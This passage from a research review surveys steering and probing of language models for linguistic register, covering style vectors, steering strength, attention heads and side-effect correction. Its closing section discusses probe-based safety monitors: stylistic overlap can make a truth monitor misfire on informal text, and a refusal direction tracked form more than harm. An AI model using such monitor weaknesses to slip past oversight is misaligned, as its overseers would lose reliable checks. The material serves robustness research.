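Tuning could make $b$ small while leaving $u$ intact, so that the model still distinguishes a chat from a report but writes both in much the same way. Tuning could also remove the differences in $u$, and the texts would look the same in either case.

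*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a parallel result outside register, that tuned models can describe a probability distribution and still fail to produce outputs that follow it. In OLMo-2, the mismatch grew at every stage of tuning. A model may therefore know how often something should occur without producing it at that rate.

The probes that separated hedged from direct requests and the slang vector that worked in nine languages both came from instruction-tuned models, so tuning probably doesn't erase such register distinctions completely. But these results don't establish that the models represent register on a continuous scale.

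A wide range of output would not settle either whether models represent register as continuous dimensions or as discrete genres. A model with only genre labels could match the average score of every human register exactly by writing a typical example of each.

OLMo-2 would allow a more direct test, since its developers have released the base model and every later stage. A researcher could give the same human texts to each version and train probes to predict dimension scores within genres, with the controls for word counts and topic described earlier. If the probes worked equally well on every version while the model's own writing covered a narrower range of scores, tuning would have left the information in place but unused. The researcher could then shift the tuned model's activations along the probe's direction as it writes, to test whether the scores of its output still shift accordingly.

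## Steering one stylistic property at a time

To shift a model's register as it writes, a researcher has to choose a direction, a strength and a place in the model to apply them. Most research on these choices concerns emotions and personas, so any conclusions about register have to be inferred from it.

### From a vector per style to a vector per dimension

A style vector is a steering vector built from mean activations, usually with several styles to contrast. At each layer, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, take the mean for a target style $t$ and subtract the mean for $s$ contrasting styles $c_j$:

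$$v(t) = \bar{a}(t) - \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\bar{a}(c_j)$$

They steer at every layer, with the same strength $\alpha$ throughout.

For register, this method would give one vector per genre, or 23 for the corpus behind Biber's dimensions. A negative strength would have no clear meaning, because subtracting the conversation vector, for example, would push a text towards the average of the other 22 genres rather than towards official documents in particular.

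A vector for Biber's first dimension would have a definite style at each end. A positive strength would make the text more involved, a negative one would make it more informational, and the size would set how far it moved. A few such vectors could replace the 23 if each genre's vector were roughly a weighted sum of them:

$$v(g) \approx \sum_k (\bar{D}_{gk} - \bar{D}_k)\, u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector for dimension $k$, $\bar{D}_{gk}$ is the genre's mean score and $\bar{D}_k$ is the mean over all genres. A researcher could fit the $u_k$ on 22 genres and try to predict the vector for the remaining genre. Success would not rule out discrete genres, and the same is true of a probe tested on held-out genres.

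Negative strengths make the most sense for Dimensions 1 and 3, where each end has its own linguistic features. On the narrative dimension, a negative strength could remove past-tense verbs but would not add any particular feature in their place.

### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Researchers often steer with a direction found by training a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether the direction that best detects a property is also the best one for changing it. The paper studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

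An invented example shows why the two might differ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Informal texts average one unit higher than formal texts on the first number and the same on the second. Within each group, each number has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, perhaps because talk about sport raises both.

The difference between the means is $(1, 0)$, but the best probe is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The second number doesn't measure formality, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first cancels the variation due to sport. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the probe ranks a random informal text above a random formal one 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the difference between the means. Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with formality.

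Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The vector $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a discriminant that adjusts for the covariance, as a good probe does, and a large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. The units of $\lambda$ are $\tau$, the average within-class variance of one activation entry.

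A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model equally on neutral text. The measure of disturbance was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering, $p_0$ and $p_T$, over a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

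The table gives the ranges across the three models. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one.

| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best $\lambda$ for probing | about $\tau$ | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ |
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Best $\lambda$ for steering | $32\tau$ to $316\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ |
| Steering effect of the best probe, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 99–111% |
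| Gain of the best intermediate direction over the mean difference | 1–10% | 27–56% |

Steering worked best in directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and property. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and depth. The mean difference itself was a much poorer probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89.

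The choice between the probe direction and the mean difference matters more for truthfulness than for sentiment. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe loses between a third and four-fifths of the effect. For sentiment, it loses almost nothing, and a direction between the two works better than either. But the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same short texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and fell to 31% in the third. The mean difference therefore seems the safer default.

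Extending this result to register is an inference, because Sadeghi and Becker used properties with two values and measured changes in the probabilities of answers or of positive and negative words, not in the style of whole texts. For a third property, whether the model lacks a correct answer, steering with the probe worked about as well as steering with the mean difference in two of the three models.

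They also transferred directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while the mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect and usually lost more than the probe did. If register behaves similarly, a steering vector may not transfer between models even when a probe does.

### Fitting a vector to dimension scores

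A steering vector fitted to Biber's dimension scores is still only a proposal. A researcher could score a corpus with Andrea Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger, the program used in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, and average a model's activations over each text. If $D_i$ is the score of text $i$, $\bar{h}_i$ is its average activation and $g(i)$ is its genre, a suitable vector would be

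$$u = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D}_{g(i)})(\bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_{g(i)})}{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D}_{g(i)})^2}$$

The steering vector is the average change in activation per point of dimension score, among texts of the same genre. A strength of 10 would add the typical difference between two such texts whose scores are ten points apart. Scoring the steered output would show whether its score had also moved ten points. Subtracting each genre's mean keeps the vector from just pointing from one genre to another, although topic would still need to be controlled for.

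If the scores were only 0 and 1 and the researcher ignored genre, $u$ would be exactly the mean difference. An ordinary regression from activations to scores would instead correspond to the covariance-adjusted probe. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives directions between the ordinary regression's and $u$, and a larger penalty brings them closer to $u$. If Sadeghi and Becker's result holds for register, the best steering vector should need a larger penalty than the best probe.

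The nearest precedent is research on emotion, where psychologists also disagree about whether to use categories or dimensions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed a mean-difference vector for each of 27 emotions. They then used ridge regression from the vectors' principal components to the model's own ratings of the emotion words to find an axis for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (calm to excited). In Llama 3.1-8B, positions on these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

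A high correlation is easy to reach with only 27 emotions to fit. A better test projected 44,728 English words onto the same axes and compared their positions with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

Steering along the valence axis raised the output's valence by up to 0.75 and lowered it by up to 0.73 on a five-point scale. Arousal rose by 0.50 but fell by only 0.16. A vector can therefore be applied in either direction and at different strengths without working equally well in both directions. The same may be true of register, especially for dimensions whose low end has no linguistic features of its own.

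Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, put the questionnaire answers of 272 Taiwanese students into prompts. They used ridge regression on the students' continuous scores to find a direction for each of 16 psychological measures, such as loneliness. They then steered along each direction and recorded how the model's answers changed on all 16 measures. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pattern of changes weakly resembled the correlations between measures among the students ($r = 0.28$). Directions built from high and low scorers gave $r = 0.14$, which could be chance. Hsu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and the results varied with the layer.

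### What readers notice

Most steering studies use a classifier or another language model to judge the output. In January 2026, Diallo and colleagues published an evaluation by 190 people. They used "style" to mean emotional tone, so they did not test register.

They built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, and used them to steer an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each of 19 prompts, the model wrote 48 texts, one for each combination of the six emotions and eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people rated the 48 texts for each prompt from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating for each vector's intended emotion.

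| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became more intense with steering, so readers notice it. The intensity of joy peaked at 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30 and then fell. Surprise did not become more intense at any strength. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the dataset had seven times as many examples of surprise as of fear.

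Comprehensibility declined for most emotions once steering strength passed about 0.15 to 0.2. Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (partial $\eta^2 = 0.488$) than on any emotion rating (at most 0.291), though the emotion figures pool texts steered towards all six emotions, which dilutes the effect. The abstract gives a larger effect for disgust (0.616), but that figure measures differences between the target emotions, not the effect of strength.

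Individual readers agreed only modestly. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, while the reliability of ten readers' average ratings was between 0.71 and 0.87. A similar study of register would need several readers per text. It would also need a more specific question than "how formal is this?", because formality and involvement don't always vary together.

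### How the output responds to strength

The response to steering is roughly linear only for small pushes. It then saturates, and the text eventually breaks down. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model that has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after texts that have the target property, minus the average after texts that lack it. Under their assumptions, adding $\alpha$ times the mean difference changes the probability of $z$ to

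$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

A token therefore gains probability while it is more typical of the target than the average prediction. As $\alpha$ grows, so does that average, until it overtakes every token except the most typical. Here is an invented example with three possible next words and a vector for informality:

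| Strength | "however" ($M=-1$) | "but" ($M=1$) | "lol" ($M=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 85% |

As steering strength increases, "but" first becomes more likely, then loses probability to "lol". The linguistic features that make up a corpus dimension could behave similarly. Contractions might peak at a moderate strength while a few slang words continue to rise. The strongest steering would then produce a caricature instead of very involved prose, so a researcher should check that several linguistic features rise together.

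Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models with concepts such as joy, evil and impoliteness. The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted. The share of completions that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, though in some cases the text degenerated into mostly punctuation.

At low steering strengths, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text (cross-entropy) rose with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled the increase in error. At very high strengths the error levelled off because the model's predictions no longer depended on the prompt.

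The simplified model also shows that discrete categories can respond smoothly to steering. Each concept is a separate set of tokens and each context belongs to exactly one concept, yet steering still produces an S-shaped curve.

Steering strength matters even more if register follows a curve, because a straight push can move the model's state off that curve. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), an experiment with artificial data showed that straight-line steering failed badly once the surface curved enough, and that the error grew with steering strength.

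Steering strengths aren't comparable between studies either, because they depend on the length of the vector and the number of layers. For summaries steered towards simpler or more complex language, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports that quality held up at strengths below 1 and fell considerably above 2, whereas Diallo and colleagues saw damage from about 0.2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which text starts to degenerate, then choosing a lower strength that expresses the concept as much as possible within an acceptable loss of quality. For a corpus dimension, the second step would instead aim for a particular score. Someone who wants prose as involved as a personal letter needs a score near 20, not the highest possible.

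### Three attention heads

Style vectors are usually added to the transformer's residual stream, the running total of what the model has computed so far. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for a more precise place to add them. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each gathering its own information from earlier tokens. Izawa and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for every head and measured how much it contributed to the vector for the whole attention step.

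Izawa et al. studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". The same three attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B contributed most to all six, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. Izawa et al. call these style modulation heads.

Steering only these heads did less damage to the text. With coherence at 80 or above, steering the three heads in Qwen could reach an average persona score of 60.7 out of 100 for humour, compared with 17.8 when steering the running total at the end of a layer. The heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The exceptions in Llama were steering towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

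MMLU, a standard knowledge test, did not detect most of the damage. As steering of the running total increased, scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even after the text had become incoherent.

The effect is somewhat less local than "three heads" implies. To test whether the heads were necessary, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen a persona in the prompt and then silenced the most important heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn. The persona faded as they did so, which suggests that heads outside layer 20 also matter. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads appeared in several layers.

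Some independent evidence supports steering locally. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), people rated a model's replies for qualities related to empathy. A localised method scored 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5 on every measure, while steering globally scored 2.5 to 3.0, but some conditions had as few as ten ratings.

Neither study tested register, and a persona that invents facts differs in content as well as style. A researcher could repeat the analysis with vectors for Biber's dimensions. If the same attention heads mattered most for involvement, narrative and persuasion, they would probably control style in general. If each dimension had its own heads, it would be easier to steer one dimension at a time.

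### Predicting when steering will work

Steering fails more often than the successful examples suggest. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. A language model judged whether each response expressed the concept and still answered the prompt. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and the range of useful strengths differed greatly between concepts.

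The concepts spanned three levels of abstraction. Low-level ones concerned surface form, such as emojis or capital letters. Mid-level ones included asking a clarifying question, and high-level ones included personas and topics. The table gives success rates averaged over all steering strengths, including those far too weak or too strong to work.

| Model and method | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
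|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mean difference | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, mean difference | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, probe | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean difference | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

Fan and colleagues found that probe directions did slightly better overall than the mean difference in two of the three models. This does not actually conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Fan and colleagues used different sets of steering strengths for the two methods and did not hold the side effect constant.

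Register is probably closer to the middle and upper levels, which is encouraging. But it shows up in the rates of surface features such as contractions, and a judge could call a text informal even if those rates hardly changed.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from no more than the first six tokens, whether steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares activations with and without steering at several layers. For mean-difference vectors, its average F1 score was about 0.8 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. Excessive steering was the easiest outcome to recognise. Using the classifier to choose which strengths to try first achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

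The first six tokens may be less informative about register, since a dimension score describes a much longer text. A researcher could probably still use them to predict that the text was about to break down.

Other methods predict whether steering will work before the model writes anything. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how closely a layer's representation of a concept lines up with the tokens the model can output. Across 24 families of concepts, the correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was between 0.72 and 0.87. For some concepts, steering had no effect at a layer where the concept was present and worked only in later layers. A probe that detects register at one layer therefore doesn't show that steering will work there.

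Prompting is often simpler than steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the two for personality, sentiment and language features, and finds that prompting does better overall. Steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest targets but fell further behind as the targets became more specific. A particular score on Biber's first dimension is a very specific target compared with a broad one like "write informally". A signed, graded vector would be most useful for reaching such a score, but no study appears to have tested whether it does so more accurately than a prompt.

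## Why steering one property moves others

Some side effects of steering are just what a dimensional picture predicts. Contractions, second-person pronouns and private verbs rise and fall together in human texts. If a model represents involvement along one direction, a vector meant only to add contractions should therefore add the other two as well. Suppose the model expresses property $j$ in proportion to an activation's position along a direction $\phi_j$. Adding $\alpha v$ then changes the property by

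$$\Delta s_j = \alpha\, \phi_j^{\top} v$$

so the vector affects every property whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

Steering a model that represented only genre labels would also have side effects, but different ones. In Biber's 1988 corpus, face-to-face conversation scores about 53 points higher than official documents on Dimension 1 (involvement), 11.5 points lower on Dimension 3 and 7.5 points lower on Dimension 5. Steering such a model from official documents towards conversation would change all three scores in roughly those proportions. If the model had a separate direction for each dimension, a researcher could raise involvement alone and get, for example, a chatty letter that still spells out everything it refers to. Testing whether steering can produce unusual combinations is therefore more informative than showing that properties move together.

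Properties can also move together when their directions are orthogonal. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so if steering changes the first word of an email from "Dear" to "Hey", the rest will probably be informal even without further steering. Switching the steering off after a few tokens would show how much of the change comes from the text already generated.

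### Friendly but less professional

The broadest evidence comes from prompts rather than vectors. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 125 papers on chatbots and picks 13 style words that researchers often put in their instructions, such as "friendly", "expert" and "polite". Eight models answered the same messages with and without an instruction to adopt one of these styles, and the replies were matched for length. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then chose which of the two replies showed more of each quality. If the reply written with the instruction wins 50% of the time, the instruction had no effect on that quality.

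In everyday conversation, asking for "friendly" replies made six of the eight models less "professional". In a larger follow-up sample, their friendly replies won on professionalism only 9% to 36% of the time. This was the top-ranked side effect for those six models, but the ranking includes only shifts in the opposite direction from what the similarity of the two words' embeddings would suggest. The ranking includes the drop in professionalism because "friendly" and "professional" are more similar than most pairs.

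Side effects were also common outside the top-ranked pairs. Across all 156 ordered pairs of different style words, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In about 56% of pairs, the difference was at least 10 points and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Similarity between the words explained only 12.9% of the variance in win rates.

Cho and colleagues observed that the style words fall into two groups. Utility words such as "expert", "professional", "informative" and "helpful" tend to raise one another, and so do interpersonal words such as "friendly", "polite", "engaging" and "empathetic". This looks much like Biber's first dimension, which contrasts conveying information with interacting with somebody. The replies give some support for the comparison. When Gemma-4-E4B was friendly, it added question marks in 21% of comparisons and often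 added apostrophes. This suggests more questions and contractions, which both count towards the interactive end of the dimension. But its most common addition was the exclamation mark, which is not on Biber's list, and adjectives such as "wonderful" can count slightly towards the informational end.

The study did not test the resemblance, because it did not compute dimension scores. A researcher could compute them by pooling the short replies to each style word.

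One axis would not explain all the results. Asking Gemma-4-E4B to be "expert" made it less "efficient", although both are utility words. Swapping the prompted and measured qualities can also reverse the effect. In everyday conversation, "helpful" prompts made replies more outgoing, but "outgoing" prompts made them less helpful. If each style word had a single unit-length direction $u$ that both produced and measured the quality, the effect of word $a$ on quality $b$ would be $u_a^{\top}u_b$, and swapping the words would change nothing. The opposite signs rule this out, but they would be possible if the direction that produces a quality differs from the one that detects it, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness.

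### Side effects of a steering vector

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of steering vectors that don't target style. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B towards and away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A language model compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered texts and proposed 1,028 differences, which one person condensed into 26 discourse properties. Adarsh and colleagues kept the 15 on which a judging model agreed reasonably well with a human, and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong).

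Steering significantly changed the score in 424 of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and property. Ambiguity rose in 94% of its tests, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Formality was less consistent, falling in 46% of tests and rising in 30%. Reasoning depth increased in Qwen but decreased in Llama and Gemma, so the side effects vary by model.

Overlap between directions may not be the main cause. Each test pools four positive and four negative steering strengths of the same sizes. Suppose a strength of $\alpha$ changes a property by $p\alpha + q\alpha^2$, where $p$ comes from overlap and $q$ from general disturbance. The first term then cancels in the average:

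$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{\alpha}(p\alpha + q\alpha^2) = q\,\overline{\alpha^2}$$

The nearly universal rise in ambiguity and contradiction therefore looks more like disturbance than overlap. However, most unsteered texts already scored 0 for ambiguity, and steering could not lower those scores further, so overlap could also have produced an average rise.

The cosine between the behaviour vector and the discourse vectors was close to zero at the middle layers, where the steering took place, and grew towards the last layers. The later layers may therefore convert a change of behaviour into a change of discourse. But the published cosines are averages over the discourse properties, so an average near zero could result from positive and negative values cancelling.

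### Cancelling a side effect

If steering makes a text less formal, a second vector could put the formality back. Consider two vectors, $A$ and $B$. Each raises its own property by 1 per unit of strength and also raises the other's by 0.4. To raise the first property by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the strengths $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

$$a + 0.4b = 1, \qquad 0.4a + b = 0$$

which gives $a = 1/(1 - 0.16) \approx 1.19$ and $b \approx -0.48$. Simply subtracting $0.4B$ from $A$ would also remove the side effect, but it would leave only 0.84 of the intended change. The extra strength on $A$ makes up the difference.

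For an overlap of $c$, the strengths are $1/(1-c^2)$ and $-c/(1-c^2)$, which reach 5.3 and −4.7 at $c = 0.9$. If the vectors have unit length and $c$ is their cosine, the squared length of the combined steering vector is $1/(1-c^2)$, or 1.2 at an overlap of 0.4 and 5.3 at 0.9. When steering is weak, damage to the text grows roughly with the square of the strength, so separating two loosely related properties adds little damage. Separating contractions from second-person pronouns could add much more if the model represents both through a single involvement direction.

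Adarsh and colleagues tried three variants of the second vector, which was the mean difference between texts where the property was strong and texts that lacked it. The same-layer variant adds this vector at the same layer as the behaviour vector, and the separate-layer variant adds it at the layer where it works best. The orthogonal variant first removes its component along the behaviour vector, much as Liu and colleagues removed the part of a figurative-language vector that other languages share.

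If the cosine in the example is 0.4, this turns $B$ into $B - 0.4A$, which changes the second property by 0.84 and leaves the first unchanged. Subtracting 0.48 times this new vector from $A$ gives $1.19A - 0.48B$, the same answer as before.

They tested the correction on six properties, using texts that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other.

| Property | Score restored | Behaviour kept, lowest to highest |
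|---|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% | 89–99% |
| Technical terms | 86% | 90–99% |
| Formality | 83% | 61–96% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% | 84–98% |
| Contextualisation | 79% | 86–97% |
| Repetition | 48% | 96–100% |

The last column gives the range across the three models and across adding or subtracting the property. The correction restored the original score in about 78% of cases. The intended behaviour remained in about 93% of those cases, so both goals were met in roughly 73% of all cases.

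Adarsh and colleagues obtained even this figure by trying increasing strengths on each text and stopping at the first one that restored the score, so noise in the judge's scores had several chances to produce an apparent success. Testing random vectors at the same strengths would show how much the repeated attempts contributed to the figure. The three variants worked about equally well. We would expect this of the same-layer and orthogonal variants if the vectors barely overlap at that layer.

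Linear correction should fail when the 0.4 in the example is not constant. For instance, contractions may peak while slang keeps rising, so strengths chosen for a small change will not cancel the side effects of a large one. Adding and subtracting can also differ in how well they work. Removing reasoning depth worked in 96% of cases, but restoring it worked in only 63%, perhaps because a chain of reasoning needs content that a constant vector can't supply. Stronger corrections sometimes overshot, so that texts that had regained the top score fell back to the middle one.

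General disturbance also makes correction difficult. If ambiguity rises whichever way the behaviour vector points, a correction that reverses sign with the vector will be wrong for one of the two directions. Adarsh and colleagues avoided this by choosing the sign for each text, which requires knowing what went wrong. Correcting many properties at once also requires measuring the effect of every vector on every property. An alternative is to make all the vectors perpendicular, but Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* that the whole set must then be recomputed for every new behaviour.

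Correcting the side effects of style words had drawbacks. Cho and colleagues tried to restore professionalism to friendly replies and made similar corrections for the other top-ranked pairs. The table shows the average changes in win rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Requested quality | Side effect, in the desired direction |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for both, as in "friendly but professional" | −13.5 | +28.5 |
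| Steering vector for the affected quality | −21.9 | +19.2 |
| Preference training | −26.9 | +29.8 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected replies | −22.1 | +26.6 |

The prompting results cover all eight models, while the results for the other methods cover only the six with open weights. Every method weakened the requested style, as we would expect from the two-property example when nobody strengthens the original push to compensate. The steering result may look worse than it should, because in a published example the steered model had no instruction to be friendly, although the stated method includes one. If the instruction was missing throughout, its absence explains some of the 21.9-point loss.

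### Keeping style apart from meaning and truth

Changing how a text is written can also change its content. One remedy is to build the style vector from texts that differ only in style. *Dressing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, called DRESS. To produce the paired texts, GPT-4 rewrote dialogue from Shakespeare's plays and from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in plain modern language. DRESS takes the difference in activations between the two versions of each line, keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation, and steers only along those. It steers in the attention heads where a probe detects style best, and steers more strongly when a token is further from the target style.

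Ma and colleagues compared DRESS with an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which uses one direction per head. For the Chinese novel, a classifier recognised the target style in 97.0% of replies with DRESS and 84.7% with the earlier method. Similarity of meaning to the unsteered reply was nearly the same, at 70.8% and 70.3%. For Shakespeare, both methods reached 99.5% on style, and DRESS scored higher on meaning, at 73.3% compared with 70.5%. These results are therefore better evidence that DRESS controls style than that it protects meaning.

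Truth needs separate protection. When Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, steered a model towards Shakespearean English, it claimed that some birds can add up as well as people. They traced such errors to attention heads that are sensitive to both style and truth, where the two directions overlap more than they do elsewhere. Their method, StyliTruth, removes the style directions from the truth directions with the projection

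$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular style directions of unit length. This extends the orthogonal variant above from one unwanted direction to several. StyliTruth then steers towards the style and towards truth at the same time.

In Chinese, 50.0% of answers were both true and informative with StyliTruth, compared with 30.6% with DRESS, though the target style appeared slightly less often with StyliTruth. Without the projection, the share was only 31.9% even with steering towards truth, so the separation seems to matter. In English, the share rose from 33.3% with DRESS to 38.9% with StyliTruth. The published percentages fit a test of 72 questions, so the English gain would be just four answers.

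*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that removes content while the model is still learning a style. The method uses adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. A language model first rewrites each training passage as plain statements that keep the events and claims but not the author's style. An adapter trained on these statements shows which directions in the activations carry content. The method projects those directions out, using the same formula, and trains a second adapter on the original passages.

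With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy at identifying which of 50 journalists wrote a text from 67.3% to 80.4%. The model also wrote in the style of 30 literary authors on subjects the researchers specified. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, similarity to the target author rose from 44.3% to 55.1%, adherence to the subject rose from 59.6% to 68.2%, and the model copied less from the training text. Removing 16 content directions instead of 4 raised adherence from 54.7% to 69.5% and changed style similarity only modestly. Four of the six style classifiers came from the same method, though the other two ranked the systems the same way.

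Wang and colleagues describe style and content as only partly separable. Register is probably harder to separate from content than an author's individual style is. People writing a contract have to state obligations, and people in a conversation have to answer each other, so removing everything connected with content may remove part of the register too. Nobody has tried any of the three methods on Biber's dimensions.

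### Word choice, word limits and judges

A few conspicuous words or punctuation marks could produce the side effects without any shared dimension. "Wonderful" and an exclamation mark make a reply sound friendly, and may by themselves make it seem unprofessional. In Gemma-4-E4B's replies, Cho and colleagues found new exclamation marks in 66.9% of the comparisons where the friendly reply lost on professionalism, and in 29.2% of those where it won. This is only a correlation. To test whether these features cause the loss, researchers could remove the exclamation marks and the warmest adjectives, then judge the replies again. If professionalism recovered completely, we wouldn't need to suppose that the model links the two qualities internally.

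The length limit may also be a cause. With about 40 words, a model that adds a greeting and good wishes has fewer left for advice, which could explain why "outgoing" prompts made replies less helpful. Adarsh and colleagues, by contrast, did not match lengths, and some of their scores correlated with word count at up to about 0.6. A vector that merely shortened the text could therefore appear to reduce its reasoning depth.

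The judges may also associate one property with another. A judge that associates warmth with being unprofessional will rate any warm reply as less professional, however expert its content, and this will look like a side effect of steering. Cho and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat the judgements for five models. It agreed with the original judge on 76% of individual comparisons, and the average win rates correlated at 0.98. Averaging removes random disagreements but not an association that both judges share. The judges also had to pick a winner each time, so a slight but consistent difference could give an extreme win rate.

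Some side effects change sign when the prompted and measured qualities are swapped, which a judge's association between the two words does not easily explain. If the judge simply treated "helpful" and "outgoing" as related, prompting for either one should have raised the score for the other. At least some of the side effects therefore probably reflect real differences between the replies.

Human checks only partly support the judge's discourse scores. The judge and the human annotator had a weighted kappa of 0.43 on whether steering had raised or lowered formality, and only 0.29 on the formality scores themselves, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Counting linguistic features instead would avoid relying on the judge.

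## Register in the monitoring of models

Overlap between directions causes side effects in steering, and it can also cause monitoring errors when no one is steering the model. A monitor checks a model as it runs and raises an alarm if, for example, a statement looks false. Many monitors are probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes are appealing partly because they reuse activations the model has already computed, which takes less compute than having another language model read all the text.

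If a monitor's direction for falsehood points partly towards informality, chatty text will score higher than formal text, whether or not it is false. A small forum study found that a direction built from refusal phrases tracked the form of a sentence more than whether its content was harmful.

### A truth probe in four registers

The best measurement of this problem comes from medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four registers, which gave 4,000 texts.

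Mishra and colleagues gave each text to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, followed by a question asking whether the answer was medically correct. They used the activation at the last token of that question to train a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They trained the probe on textbook versions of 400 of the 500 medical questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers.

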